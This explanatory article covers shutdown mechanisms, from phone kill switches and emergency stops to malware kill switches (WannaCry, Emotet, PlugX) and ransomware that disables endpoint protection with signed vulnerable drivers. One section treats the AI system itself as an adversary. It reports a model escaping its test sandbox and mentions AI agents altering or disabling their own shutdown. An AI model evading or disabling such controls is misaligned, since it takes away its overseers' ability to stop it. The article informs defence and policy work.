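# Shutdown mechanisms that attackers exploit, from malware kill switches to tampered defenses

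## What a shutdown mechanism is and how it can be turned against its owner

A shutdown mechanism is any means of stopping a system or limiting what it does. Factories, trains, phones and computers have them, and governments now want them for artificial intelligence. A shutdown mechanism is often the last control left to the people in charge of a system when the others have failed, which also makes it worth attacking. An attacker who can trigger it can halt the system whenever they choose, and one who can disable it can keep the system running when its owner needs it to stop.

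### Kill switches, emergency stops and tamper protection

A kill switch is a command, signal or condition that makes software or a device stop working. Most smartphone owners carry one as protection against theft, and California law requires it in phones made since July 2015 and sold in the state. *SB 962* (2014), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection, lists the requirements in the June version of the bill. The switch had to disable calls, texts, browsing and apps for anyone but the authorized user, even after a factory reset. Emergency calls had to keep working, and an owner who recovered the phone had to be able to restore it. The bill's author wanted the switch on by default so that thieves would expect most stolen phones to be worthless, an effect the committee's staff compared to herd immunity from vaccination.

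An emergency stop brings a machine or process to a safe halt at once. Examples include the brake handle in a subway car and the red button on a factory machine. The European Union's machinery regulation, which according to the manufacturer ABB applies to machines that reach the market from January 20, 2027, requires that people be able to see the device and reach it quickly, and that it work in every operating mode. Once someone activates it, the stop command must hold until someone deliberately releases the device, and even then the machine must not restart by itself. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

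Tamper protection stops unauthorized people and programs from changing or disabling a security or safety function. Windows computers have it by default. Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* explains that other apps cannot change the main antivirus settings while the protection is on, but an administrator still can through the Windows Security app. Antivirus software is a shutdown mechanism because it stops malicious programs. Intruders have good reason to disable it first because, according to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, they can install malware and reach data more easily when security features are off.

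### What "AI kill switch" means in 2026

Several bills and state proposals of 2026 call for an "AI kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe it as a way to rapidly interrupt an AI system's operation or to restrict activities that contribute to an ongoing incident. They identify possible switches at many levels, from chips and data centers to the software and network connections through which an AI system acts. At each level, some organization has the technical control to carry out a shutdown, but it may not be the AI's developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad measures. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data center can disconnect one chip or everything in the building.

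The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can cut off that customer's access. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) has escaped its test environment unnoticed, several organizations may need to take several broader measures at once. Whoever orders the shutdown has to know where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

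In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said that a factory has one big switch that shuts off every machine, while for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality." Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was less worried about single sites, where unplugging a cable may be enough, but thought a worldwide stop almost impossible. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

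### False stops and failed stops

A shutdown mechanism can shut a system down when it should not (a false stop) or fail to shut it down when it should (a failed stop). Engineers of industrial safety systems have long made the same distinction. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand ask whether a safety system might fail to act on demand and whether it might act without a demand.

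False stops, in which a machine halts needlessly, can do serious harm, as failed stops can. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that false stops interrupt production, strain equipment, and require a restart, which carries its own risks. Some are directly dangerous, such as an airbag that inflates during normal driving. They also reduce confidence, and people who no longer trust a safety device tend to get rid of it. Marty Ahrens of the National Fire Protection Association, in Security Sales & Integration's *What the Numbers Tell Us About False Fire Alarms*, names nuisance alarms as the leading reason people deliberately disable smoke alarms. Repeated false stops can therefore lead to a failed stop, because a disabled device can't act when it is needed.

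Making one error rarer often makes the other more common, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a pipeline has one shutoff valve, which sticks open on one emergency in a hundred and closes for no reason once in ten years. The operator adds a second, identical valve further along the pipe, so that either can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently, both stick on only one emergency in ten thousand. But either can now close without cause, so the pipeline suffers a false stop about once every five years. In general, with *n* such valves, the chance of a failed stop falls from *p* to *p*ⁿ while the rate of false stops rises from *λ* to *nλ*. (The real gain in safety is smaller, because one cause, such as dirt in the pipe, can jam both valves.)

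The opposite arrangement, in which two devices must agree before anything stops, cuts nuisance shutdowns. But it doubles the chance that the system will fail to shut down when needed, according to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*. Voting among three or more redundant controllers can reduce both errors but requires more equipment.

Sensitivity involves the same trade-off. A fire detector that reacts to fainter evidence will catch more fires but also mistake more reflections of the sun for flames. The trade-off also applies to human judgment. According to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026), a commentator's blog post, OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify whether an alert about a misbehaving model is legitimate. This check prevents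 shutdowns over false alarms, but in a real emergency it could let the model keep running for up to half an hour longer.

Both errors would have serious consequences for AI. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organizations to plan for one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Ordering the local utility to cut the electricity might therefore not shut a data center down.

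### Stop signals and keep-alive signals

Many shutdown mechanisms are controlled by remote messages, and designs differ in what happens when no message arrives. A system with a stop signal keeps running until the signal arrives, while a system with a keep-alive signal runs only as long as it keeps receiving the signal. The California phone switch uses a stop signal. Under the statute, in Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), the switch takes effect "once initiated and successfully communicated to the smartphone," so a phone out of reach of any network keeps working. A lawn mower whose engine cuts out when the user lets go of the handle follows the keep-alive principle, with the user's grip serving as the signal.

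The effect of interference depends on whether a system halts when it receives a stop signal or when it stops receiving a keep-alive signal. An attacker can cause a failed stop, in which the system keeps running when it should have halted, by blocking a stop signal or forging a keep-alive signal. Forging a stop signal or blocking a keep-alive signal causes a false stop, which halts a healthy system.

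The European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machines to halt if they receive a stop signal, and also if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. This is sensible for heavy machines that move among people, although it causes a false stop whenever the radio link drops for too long. Nitzberg suggested a keep-alive signal for AI as well. Each data-center chip would receive a message from "the authorities" every minute and would not operate without it. An AI system that had slipped out of control could then run for at most about a minute after the messages stopped, unless it had found a way to forge them or remove the check. But an attacker who cut the link, or an ordinary outage at the sender's end, would halt the whole data center just as fast. A longer interval would prevent some of these false stops but let a runaway system run for longer.

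### Authentication, fail-safe design and the open button

Authentication means checking that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it more broadly as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before granting access. It is the obvious defense against forged signals, and the European regulation requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to the intended control units. But it fails if an attacker learns the secret it relies on. Fortune's *Is a mandatory kill switch the solution to smartphone theft?* (2014) included a warning that someone who knew the owner's password could kill the phone. Authentication also adds some risk of failed stops while protecting against false ones, because an operator who has lost the password in an emergency cannot trigger the shutdown.

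A fail-safe system is designed so that a fault leaves it in a safe state. That often means stopped, but not always fully, as with the phone that can still call 911, and an aircraft in flight has no safe way to switch everything off. NIST's glossary entry for *fail safe* adds the caution that the failure "still might cause a security compromise." Engineers usually think of faults as accidents, but an attacker can cause one on purpose. A system that halts whenever a cable breaks will also halt when an attacker cuts the cable, though halting is still the better choice for a machine that could crush someone.

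Emergency stops usually require no authentication, because a bystander who sees a coworker's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to look for a supervisor with a key. Under the European regulation, a machine with several control positions must lock out the others while one is in use, except for the stop controls, which must work from every position.

New York's subway shows the risk of such openness. Gothamist's *Why riders can easily trip emergency brakes on NYC’s subway trains* (2024) reported that one pull of a handle stops a train, and vandals do it hundreds of times a year. FOX 5 New York's *Pranksters pulling emergency brakes on subways pose real danger to passengers* gave the transit authority's figures for 2023 as 1,748 pulls and more than 7,365 delays. Only 30 of the pulls were for a real emergency. In January 2024 vandals pulled the brake on a 1 train and forced it out of service.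 The train passed a red signal on its way to the yard, amNewYork reported, and the collision that followed derailed two trains and injured more than two dozen people. The brake had worked as intended, and the harm came from moving the disabled train afterward.

Still, a subway vandal has to be on the train, where other passengers can see who pulled the handle. That requirement partly substitutes for authentication. A stop signal sent by radio or over the internet lacks this protection, so unless the designer adds a check on the sender, anyone who can send the signal can trigger the stop.

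### What adversaries do, and who they are

An adversary can find a shutdown mechanism, trigger it or disable it. Finding it does no damage, but it is the first step whenever the owner has relied on secrecy. Triggering it causes a false stop, and disabling it sets up a failed stop. MITRE's *Inhibit Response Function*, part of a public catalog of attackers' methods, covers disabling in industrial systems, where intruders block commands on their way to equipment, suppress alarms, or change passwords to lock operators out. Some intruders shut down a protective device through its own built-in shutdown function. This false stop of the device leads to a failed stop of whatever it protects. MITRE also notes that safety functions are idle most of the time, so everything can appear normal after someone has altered them. The owner may not discover the tampering until an emergency.

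Adversaries differ in the access they start with. An outsider has no legitimate access and must break in, forge a signal or use a control that is open to everyone. The digital-rights group EFF opposed the California phone bill in 2014 partly because of outsiders, arguing that malicious actors, as well as the police, could exploit a switch present in every phone.

An insider is someone who has or once had legitimate access, such as an employee, a former employee whose account still works, or a relative who knows the password. Rasmussen's *Smartphone “kill switch” bill facing unusual opposition* reports that the phone industry's lobby used this threat against the same bill, arguing that abusers could remotely disable a victim's phone. One supporter of the bill called the argument outrageous. The weakness is real, whatever the lobby's motives, because authentication does little against a person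 whose credentials are genuine.

The last possible adversary is the controlled system itself. Unlike a lathe, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer might find and change the program meant to halt it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing it. Escaping a sandbox differs from disabling an off switch, but both require getting around a limit that the operators set. Researchers would like AI agents to have corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible for them.

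"Adversary" here means whoever acts against the mechanism's owner. When the owner is a criminal running malware, the adversary is the defender. The table classifies the cases in later sections using this definition.

| Case | Adversary | Action | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware kill switches, WannaCry to PlugX | Outsiders (the defenders) | Find and trigger | False stop, for the malware's operators |
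| Ransomware against endpoint protection | Outsiders who have broken in | Disable | Failed stop |
| Polish railways, 2023 | Outsiders | Trigger | False stop |
| Triton, industrial safety system | Outsiders who have broken in | Tamper with the safety controller | False stop, with a failed stop possible |
| Remotely managed equipment | Former employees and intruders | Trigger | False stop |
| Robotaxis and language models in public use | Outsiders | Trigger | False stop |
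| Language models in shutdown experiments | The controlled system | Disable | Failed stop |
| Off switches in AI chips | Outsiders or the chips' owners | Trigger or disable | Either |

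## Kill switches found in malware, from WannaCry to PlugX

Some malware stops running when it receives a certain command or meets a certain condition. Defenders who discover this trigger can shut down every copy they can reach, whether criminals or spies operate it. (Ransomware groups do the reverse when they switch off a victim's security software.) The best-known case is WannaCry, which a British researcher halted in May 2017, several hours before he realized it.

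### How Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. It was also a worm, so it copied itself between computers without anyone having to open an attachment. It spread through a flaw in Windows, using an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. Ullrich (2017) noted in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary* that Microsoft had patched the flaw in March, but enough computers remained unpatched for the worm to spread quickly through large organizations worldwide. According to Connecticut College, it infected a third of the hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service, which had to cancel 19,494 appointments.

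The outbreak began at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday, May 12. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old who worked for the security company Kryptos Logic, had the week off. He described what happened in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on the blog he ran as MalwareTech. He came back from lunch to find reports of infected hospital systems across the country, got a copy of the malware from a fellow researcher and ran it on a test machine. It tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned, so he registered it.

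This was routine work. Malware often takes its orders from a domain, and Hutchins had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. He pointed each one at a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive traffic meant for the malware's operators. Every infected computer that connects to a sinkhole reveals its internet address, so researchers can count and map the infections and warn the victims. Occasionally the owner of a sinkhole can also control the malware, and Hutchins's team routinely checked for this.

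With WannaCry, owning the domain was enough to trigger the kill switch. Each new copy of the worm first tried to connect to the domain, and it encrypted the computer's files and searched for more victims only if the connection failed. As long as nobody owned the domain, every attempt failed. Once Hutchins's sinkhole began to answer, every new copy that could reach it exited without doing any harm.

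At first nobody involved knew this. An analyst from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, asked Hutchins for his copy of the malware and could not get it to do anything, because the domain was already live. Early that evening an employee who had read the code told Hutchins that registering the domain had triggered the encryption on everyone's computers. Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint had just tweeted the opposite. Hutchins settled the matter by running the worm himself. Nothing happened while the domain was reachable, but when he changed a setting on the test machine so that the connection would fail, the worm encrypted the machine.

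By May 20, computers at 416,989 different internet addresses had contacted the sinkhole, according to a count by Hutchins that IBTimes India reproduced. The count excludes people who visited the site manually. It is only a rough guide to the number of infected machines, because an office can share one address and a home computer may use several in a month.

WannaCry had a second stop condition. Ullrich reported that it would not run on a computer where a particular entry already existed in the Windows settings database. A security company released a tool that created the entry. This protected only one computer at a time, but it did not depend on a server.

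### Deliberate kill switch or clumsy test

The developers of a worm that anyone could stop by buying a domain may have wanted a kill switch in case the worm got out of hand. They would then have triggered the switch by registering the domain themselves.

Hutchins came to prefer another explanation, that the domain check was meant to detect the sandboxes in which researchers run malware. Some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even one that does not exist. Malware authors can exploit this by having their program contact an unregistered domain. If the domain responds, which it would not on an ordinary computer, the program exits before the researcher can see what it does.

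The Necurs malware contacted five random domains and exited only if all five led to the same address, so registering one of them could not have stopped it. WannaCry used a single hard-coded domain, so one registration was enough to make every connected computer look like a sandbox.

The security company Sophos also judged the sandbox test more likely. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither explanation satisfactory. Researchers routinely register suspicious domains, so WannaCry's authors should have expected someone to take this one quickly, and there were better ways to build a kill switch or detect a sandbox. But this objection is mainly about the authors' competence, and incompetent authors could have had either motive. The sandbox test still fits the facts better because it requires an unregistered domain, while people who wanted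 a switch for their own use had good reason to keep others from controlling it.

Grooten was responding to a third theory. After the FBI arrested Hutchins over separate malware, a banking trojan, some people suggested that he had planted the switch in WannaCry himself to become a hero. Grooten, who knew him, replied that someone was bound to register the domain and that Hutchins was merely the first to do so.

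### Why the domain needed defending

Each new copy of the worm stopped only if it received a response from the sinkhole. If the sinkhole went down, or if something blocked an infected computer from reaching it, the worm would run as before. Hutchins and his colleagues therefore had to protect the sinkhole's web server from people who wanted to take it down.

Hutchins told Wired that the attacks began almost as soon as the news was out, in an interview quoted in IBTimes UK's *What are the WannaCry hackers doing now*. Attackers used copies of the Mirai malware to flood the sinkhole with junk traffic from networks of hijacked devices. The floods reached 20 gigabits per second, according to Hackread's *Hackers trying to bring back WannaCry attacks by DDoSing its KillSwitch*. IBTimes UK blamed WannaCry's own operators, but Hutchins thought other hackers were trying to restart the worm for fun,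 since they would make no money from it. Someone also tried to steal the domain, Hutchins wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch*.

A successful flood of traffic to the domain would not have revived every infection at once. In BGR's *Hackers Are Trying To Bring The WannaCry Ransomware Back From The Dead*, Matt Olney of Talos explained that the worm stopped looking for new victims 24 hours after installing itself. But he also said already encrypted computers were in a "zombie state", ready to become active again if the domain disappeared.

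Some defenders disabled the kill switch on their own networks by blocking its domain. Security teams routinely block any domain that malware contacts, but this worm went ahead only if it failed to connect. Ullrich told network administrators to make sure their computers could reach the domain directly or, if that was impossible, to set up a substitute website inside their own network and send the worm's requests there. In a comment under Ullrich's summary, a Dutch reader said his internet provider had disconnected him because his browser had looked up the domain after he opened a page that linked to it. Any infected computer on that connection would also have lost the kill switch's protection.

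Police could also mistake a helpful server for a criminal one. Hutchins thanked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for making sure that nobody did this to his sinkholes. WannaCry communicated with its operators through Tor, a network of volunteer-run relay servers that hides where internet traffic comes from. The Hacker News (2017) reported that French authorities seized at least six Tor servers within days of the outbreak. A volunteer known as Aeris explained on the Tor Project mailing list (2017) that a large French company had caught the worm, and its administrators had reported every unfamiliar address that their computers contacted. That list could just as easily have included the sinkhole.

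New versions of WannaCry with different domains appeared over the weekend. The researcher msuiche (2017) registered one of these domains and stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the infection. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the security company registered another on May 15 and saw one connection a second. Whoever made that version had changed the domain but left the check in place. Hutchins had warned that attackers could delete the check, in which case registering a domain would not have helped. He urged everyone to install the Windows patch, which fixed the underlying flaw.

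### Sunburst and the intruders' other footholds

In December 2020 defenders stopped another piece of malware through a domain, this time one that belonged to the attackers. The malware, Sunburst, was a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. Intruders had slipped it into updates for Orion, a SolarWinds program that US agencies and large corporations used to monitor their networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that nearly 18,000 customers may have received it.

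Sunburst regularly looked up the internet address of the attackers' domain. According to Duo, the security company FireEye identified about a dozen ranges of addresses that made Sunburst shut itself down and not run again. FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, the domain's registrar, to change the address that the lookup returned. Unit 42, a threat research group, dates the takeover of the domain to December 15. From then on, copies of Sunburst that looked up the domain received an address that made them quit.

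The companies used GoDaddy's control over the domain's record to change the response to a DNS lookup that the malware was already making. They did not need a warrant to enter anyone's computer because they never entered one.

By then, the intruders had been inside some networks for months. FireEye said that in the intrusions it had seen, they had quickly set up other ways back in, which the kill switch would not remove. SecurityWeek reported that at targets that interested them, they had installed a second backdoor, Teardrop, and a copy of the attack tool Cobalt Strike. The switch therefore worked best on networks of little interest to the intruders. On the other networks, an administrator who saw Sunburst stop might wrongly conclude that the intrusion was over.

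### Emotet and the police update

In January 2021, police used Emotet's own update system against it. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers under one group's control, and its operators used it to deliver other malware, including ransomware. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers worldwide that had been part of it at some point between April 2020 and January 2021. One victim, a school district in North Carolina, had been without its network for about two weeks and lost more than $1.4 million.

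An FBI agent described the Emotet operation under oath in the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). Infected computers contacted Emotet's servers roughly every fifteen minutes and downloaded updates from them. Police outside the United States gained access to some of these servers and replaced an update with their own file, which changed Emotet's encryption keys and replaced its list of criminal servers with police servers. The criminals could then no longer reach the infected computers. Each computer instead contacted a sinkhole, which recorded its address so that the authorities could notify the owner. The police file did not remove any ransomware or password stealer that Emotet had already installed.

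More than 45,000 computers in the United States appeared to be infected, but by February 19, more than three weeks into the operation, only about 2,000 had received the police file. To receive it, a computer had to be switched on and contact the server where the police had replaced the update.

The legal authority in the United States was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which allows one magistrate judge to authorize remote searches of hacked computers if they are in five or more judicial districts. The February application was the fourth for Emotet, and each new warrant gave the police two more weeks. The FBI was not sure it needed a warrant, because foreign officers had replaced the file on a server abroad. The agent asked for one "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court later treated the FBI and the foreign police as partners in a joint operation.

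### Mozi's signed command

Nobody has publicly established who shut down Mozi, a botnet of home routers, digital cameras and similar devices. According to The Record, it had infected more than 1.5 million devices since 2019. Its activity collapsed in India on August 8, 2023, and in China on August 16. Researchers at the security company ESET found the cause on September 27 and described it in *Who killed Mozi*.

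Someone sent devices infected with Mozi a message eight times, each time instructing them to download an update. The update stopped and replaced the original malware. It also disabled some of each device's services, including one for remote login, and closed several network ports. It kept Mozi's foothold on the device but had almost none of the original malware's other functions.

The message carried a valid digital signature. To sign commands, a botnet's operators create a pair of matching keys, keep the private key secret, and build the public key into the malware. Each infected device uses the public key to check signatures and can ignore commands that fail. Only someone with the private key can sign a command, so an outsider who learns exactly what a stop command looks like still cannot send one that the devices will accept.

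ESET therefore suspected that the command came from either Mozi's creators or the Chinese police, who could have forced the creators to cooperate. The Record noted that China had arrested the creators in 2021, which makes police involvement plausible. It also means that the botnet kept running for about two years afterward. ESET took the order of events, first India and then China a week later, as a sign that the sender acted deliberately. If the police did send the command, they have not said so or named a legal basis for it.

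Mozi remained active after its shutdown. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of 12,501 infected devices a day over ten months of monitoring in 2025. Other researchers had measured similar numbers before the shutdown, about 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019.

The Mozi botnet has no central server that someone could seize. Each infected device stores a copy of the malware and passes it on to others. Half of the infections that Mohammed and colleagues tracked lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but new ones kept replacing them. A few devices kept the network connected. Throughout the measurements, 83 devices stayed active, and 71 percent of the others had at least one of them in their contact lists.

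Mozi recovered partly because its shutdown command worked only on devices that received it in August and September 2023. Any device that missed it could go on spreading the original malware. Every new copy of WannaCry, by contrast, checked the domain before it did anything else, so the switch worked on future infections for as long as the sinkhole stayed up. Mohammed and colleagues found no sign that anyone was still developing Mozi, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. But the infected devices still followed their operators' old instructions, and the researchers concluded that the operators could revive the botnet.

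### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

Hackers linked to the Chinese state have used PlugX to spy on computers for more than a decade. In 2020 the group Mustang Panda gave the malware the ability to copy itself through USB flash drives, and it spread far beyond any plausible list of targets. Infected computers received commands from a server at one fixed IP address. By September 2023 the server appeared to be down, and the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. In six months about 2.5 million different IP addresses contacted Sekoia's sinkhole, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

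Aimé and Meslay (2024), who led the project, explained in their conference talk *Unplugging PlugX* that the malware did not use public-key cryptography, so infected computers could not tell the hackers' commands from anyone else's. One command told PlugX to delete itself, and the same short reply from the server worked on every machine. But this command did not clean the infected flash drive, which could bring the malware back. The researchers also wrote a program that would clean the computer and any drive plugged into it at the time. They called this option "very intrusive" because it rearranged folders and deleted files on people's drives.

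Sekoia worried about the legal consequences of a mass cleanup, so it left the decision to national authorities. It built a web portal where they could choose which networks to disinfect, and the sinkhole then replied to infected computers on those networks. Most of the operations used the simple delete command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that authorities went ahead in ten countries, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie. The sinkhole sent 59,475 replies to 5,539 addresses, nearly eleven per address. Some of these addresses probably had many computers behind them, and some computers may have been reinfected from a flash drive.

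In the United States, the FBI obtained nine consecutive warrants between August 2024 and the last one's expiry on January 3, 2025, all under the provision it had used for Emotet. The operation deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. An FBI agent described the procedure in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which supported the ninth warrant. When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and its French partners requested its IP address to confirm that it was in the United States, then sent the delete command. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. That number is hard to compare with the 4,258 computers and networks because one computer can use several addresses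 over time, but the agent expected that many infected machines remained.

### Open switches and signed ones

Whoever finds an unprotected kill switch first can use it. Hutchins only had to register a domain, and Sekoia only had to pay $7 for an address. They were lucky that no criminal had done so before them. The owner of the PlugX address could send any command the malware understood, not just shut it down. Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone able to intercept traffic on its way to the server could do the same. A rival gang or another country's spies could have taken over tens of thousands of computers. The researchers advised never assuming that an abandoned botnet is harmless.

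Sunburst and Emotet fall between these cases and Mozi. Their operators still controlled the domain or servers, so defenders could not simply buy them and needed help from a registrar or from police who could get into the servers. With that help, the malware followed the defenders' instructions just as it had followed the operators'.

Mozi's signature protected it against all of this. Researchers could watch the botnet in detail from 2019 to 2023, but there is no sign that anyone without the private key ever used its update system to stop it. The authentication worked as the operators would have wanted, but it also made the shutdown depend on the few people who held the key, and the botnet kept running while they were unwilling or unable to use it. A legitimate owner who signs stop commands runs the same risk that a system can't be stopped when needed.

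### Changing strangers' computers

The malware that Hutchins and the companies behind the Sunburst shutdown stopped had contacted a server, received an answer and quit, so they altered nothing on anyone's computer. The Emotet, Mozi and PlugX operations did change or delete software on other people's machines. Most of the owners had not agreed to this and did not know their machines were infected.

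Sekoia had reason to be careful. The American computer crime statute quoted in the PlugX affidavit makes it an offense to send a command that intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorization, and it defines damage to include impairing a program or making it unavailable. Malware is a program, so a volunteer who deletes it from a stranger's computer could arguably be breaking the same law that the malware's writers broke. A warrant removes this problem by supplying the authorization.

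In the comments under Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), one reader objected that an exception was justified only in an emergency that nobody could deal with in any other reasonable way, and that PlugX was not an emergency because it had been active for years. Another reader argued that cutting infected customers off from the internet instead would disable every device in the house and leave the malware in place. The owner, still unaware of the malware, could then carry the infected computer to the next hotspot.

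The FBI agent addresses most of these concerns in the affidavit. The delete command was part of the malware, and the FBI had tested it and found it did not affect legitimate files or functions. The command sent none of the owners' content to the government, and the warrant did not permit the FBI to collect any. The agent asked to delay notice to the owners until January 11, 2025, because early publicity would have given the hackers a chance to modify the malware and keep their access. The FBI would then send a copy of the warrant to the victims' internet providers, ask them to pass it on, and publish a notice on its website.

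These are good answers on harm and privacy. On consent, the affidavit offers only notice after the fact, which depended on internet providers forwarding a message. The court also heard only one side, since the application was secret and no owner could contest it. There was no emergency either, because Sekoia and the French police already controlled the server and the hackers could no longer use that address to give orders. The case for deletion therefore has to rest on what might happen later. The sinkhole protects the victims only while someone friendly holds the address and nobody intercepts the traffic, and an infected flash drive can carry the malware to new computers in the meantime. These risks are a reasonable ground for acting, though acting on them is closer to removing a hazard than to stopping a crime in progress.

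American courts have accepted similar requests both before and since the Emotet case. In April 2021, the FBI sought permission under the same rule to remove web shells, small programs that give intruders remote control, from privately owned Microsoft Exchange mail servers (US Department of Justice, 2021). In January 2024, a court-authorized operation neutralized a network of hundreds of small office and home routers controlled by Russian military intelligence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. In an earlier and much larger operation, French police took over the botnet of Retadup, malware that used its victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency, and removed the malware from 850,000 machines, according to IBTimes UK's *French police hijack botnet, kill 850,000 malwares remotely*.

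Other governments have been more hesitant. When Sekoia offered its PlugX data, 34 countries asked for the records of infected networks, which they could use to warn the owners. Twenty-two expressed interest in removing the malware remotely, but fewer than half of them did.

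## Ransomware tools that disable endpoint protection

Ransomware gangs often keep security software from stopping them by switching it off shortly before they encrypt a victim's files. *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (Poireault, 2026) describes a quarterly report in which the security company Halcyon found that the practice was growing even as ransomware attacks declined.

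### What EDR does and why it needs high privileges

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches a network's endpoints (its laptops, desktops and servers) for signs of attack, and can block a program or isolate a machine. Traditional antivirus software mainly looks for files it recognizes as malicious, while EDR also tracks what programs do, so it can catch malware that nobody has seen before. A program on each computer, called the sensor, monitors activity and reports to a central console, where the organization's security staff see the alerts.

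Ransomware is hard to hide from this kind of monitoring because it has to change many files quickly. Governments have bought EDR widely for that reason. By 2023, 40 percent of US states were supplying it to their local governments, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026).

Windows runs software at two levels, user mode and kernel mode. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each has its own memory and must go through the operating system to reach anything else. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode and controls memory, files, devices and every running program. Drivers, the programs Windows uses to operate hardware, often run in kernel mode too.

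EDR products have no hardware to operate, but they usually install drivers so that they can run in the kernel. From there they can observe each program as it starts and each file as it changes, and can intervene before the action is complete. Sophos, an EDR vendor, describes some of its techniques as reaching "deep into the internals of the platform". The security company Akamai notes that EDR runs with the highest privileges because it needs access to sensitive parts of the operating system.

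### What tamper protection promises

An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account can stop almost any program on a computer. Tamper protection is supposed to make the security software an exception. Windows 8.1 and later can run security software as a protected process, and most modern endpoint products use this feature. Akamai explains that no user can terminate a protected process and that unprotected programs cannot access its memory.

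Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product for organizations, adds further safeguards for its own services, files and settings. A company's security team can manage the settings centrally so that the person using the laptop can't change them. When the team needs to make a change that the protection blocks, it can put the device into troubleshooting mode. Microsoft says the protected settings revert when the mode ends.

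Microsoft does not say outright whether a company's local administrators can change tamper protection. It says only that the feature "in general" helps prevent users from changing security settings, and it recommends separate rules to keep malware out of the kernel. The Center for Internet Security warns that tamper safeguards in EDR products are not always on by default, and that staff sometimes disable them by accident during installation.

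### How a genuine driver defeats the protection

Programs in user mode cannot shut down protected processes, but code running in the kernel can. Windows therefore restricts which drivers can load into the kernel. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, it checks that each driver is signed by an authority Microsoft trusts. An attacker who wrote a malicious driver would have trouble getting it signed.

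Intruders can disable endpoint protection by installing a genuine, signed driver with a flaw that lets other programs misuse it. Manufacturers have released many such drivers. Windows allows administrators to install drivers, so an intruder with administrator rights can install one of these and exploit its flaw to act from the kernel. From there, the intruder can terminate the endpoint detection and response (EDR) product or cut off the Windows notifications it relies on. The technique works even if the victim doesn't own the hardware or software the driver was written for. Security researchers call it "bring your own vulnerable driver".

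The driver used in these attacks correctly passes the signature check, because it came from a trusted manufacturer and nobody has altered it. The check authenticates the driver but does not show that it is free of flaws.

Intruders can choose from many vulnerable signed drivers. The Center for Internet Security cites academic research that identified more than 900, and researchers are still finding others. *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces what a driver does inside the kernel, which most public malware sandboxes ignore. The researchers ran it on 8,779 malware samples that loaded 773 different signed drivers. It flagged 48 drivers as suspicious, and the researchers examined these by hand and found seven with previously unreported vulnerabilities.

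Attackers may not even need a flaw to disable endpoint protection. In August 2026, the security company Check Point showed that a driver that Microsoft Defender uses to remove stubborn malware could be made to delete Defender's own components. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) reported that nobody had seen the technique in a real attack. Microsoft said the technique did not meet the criteria for an immediate fix because an attacker would already need administrator rights.

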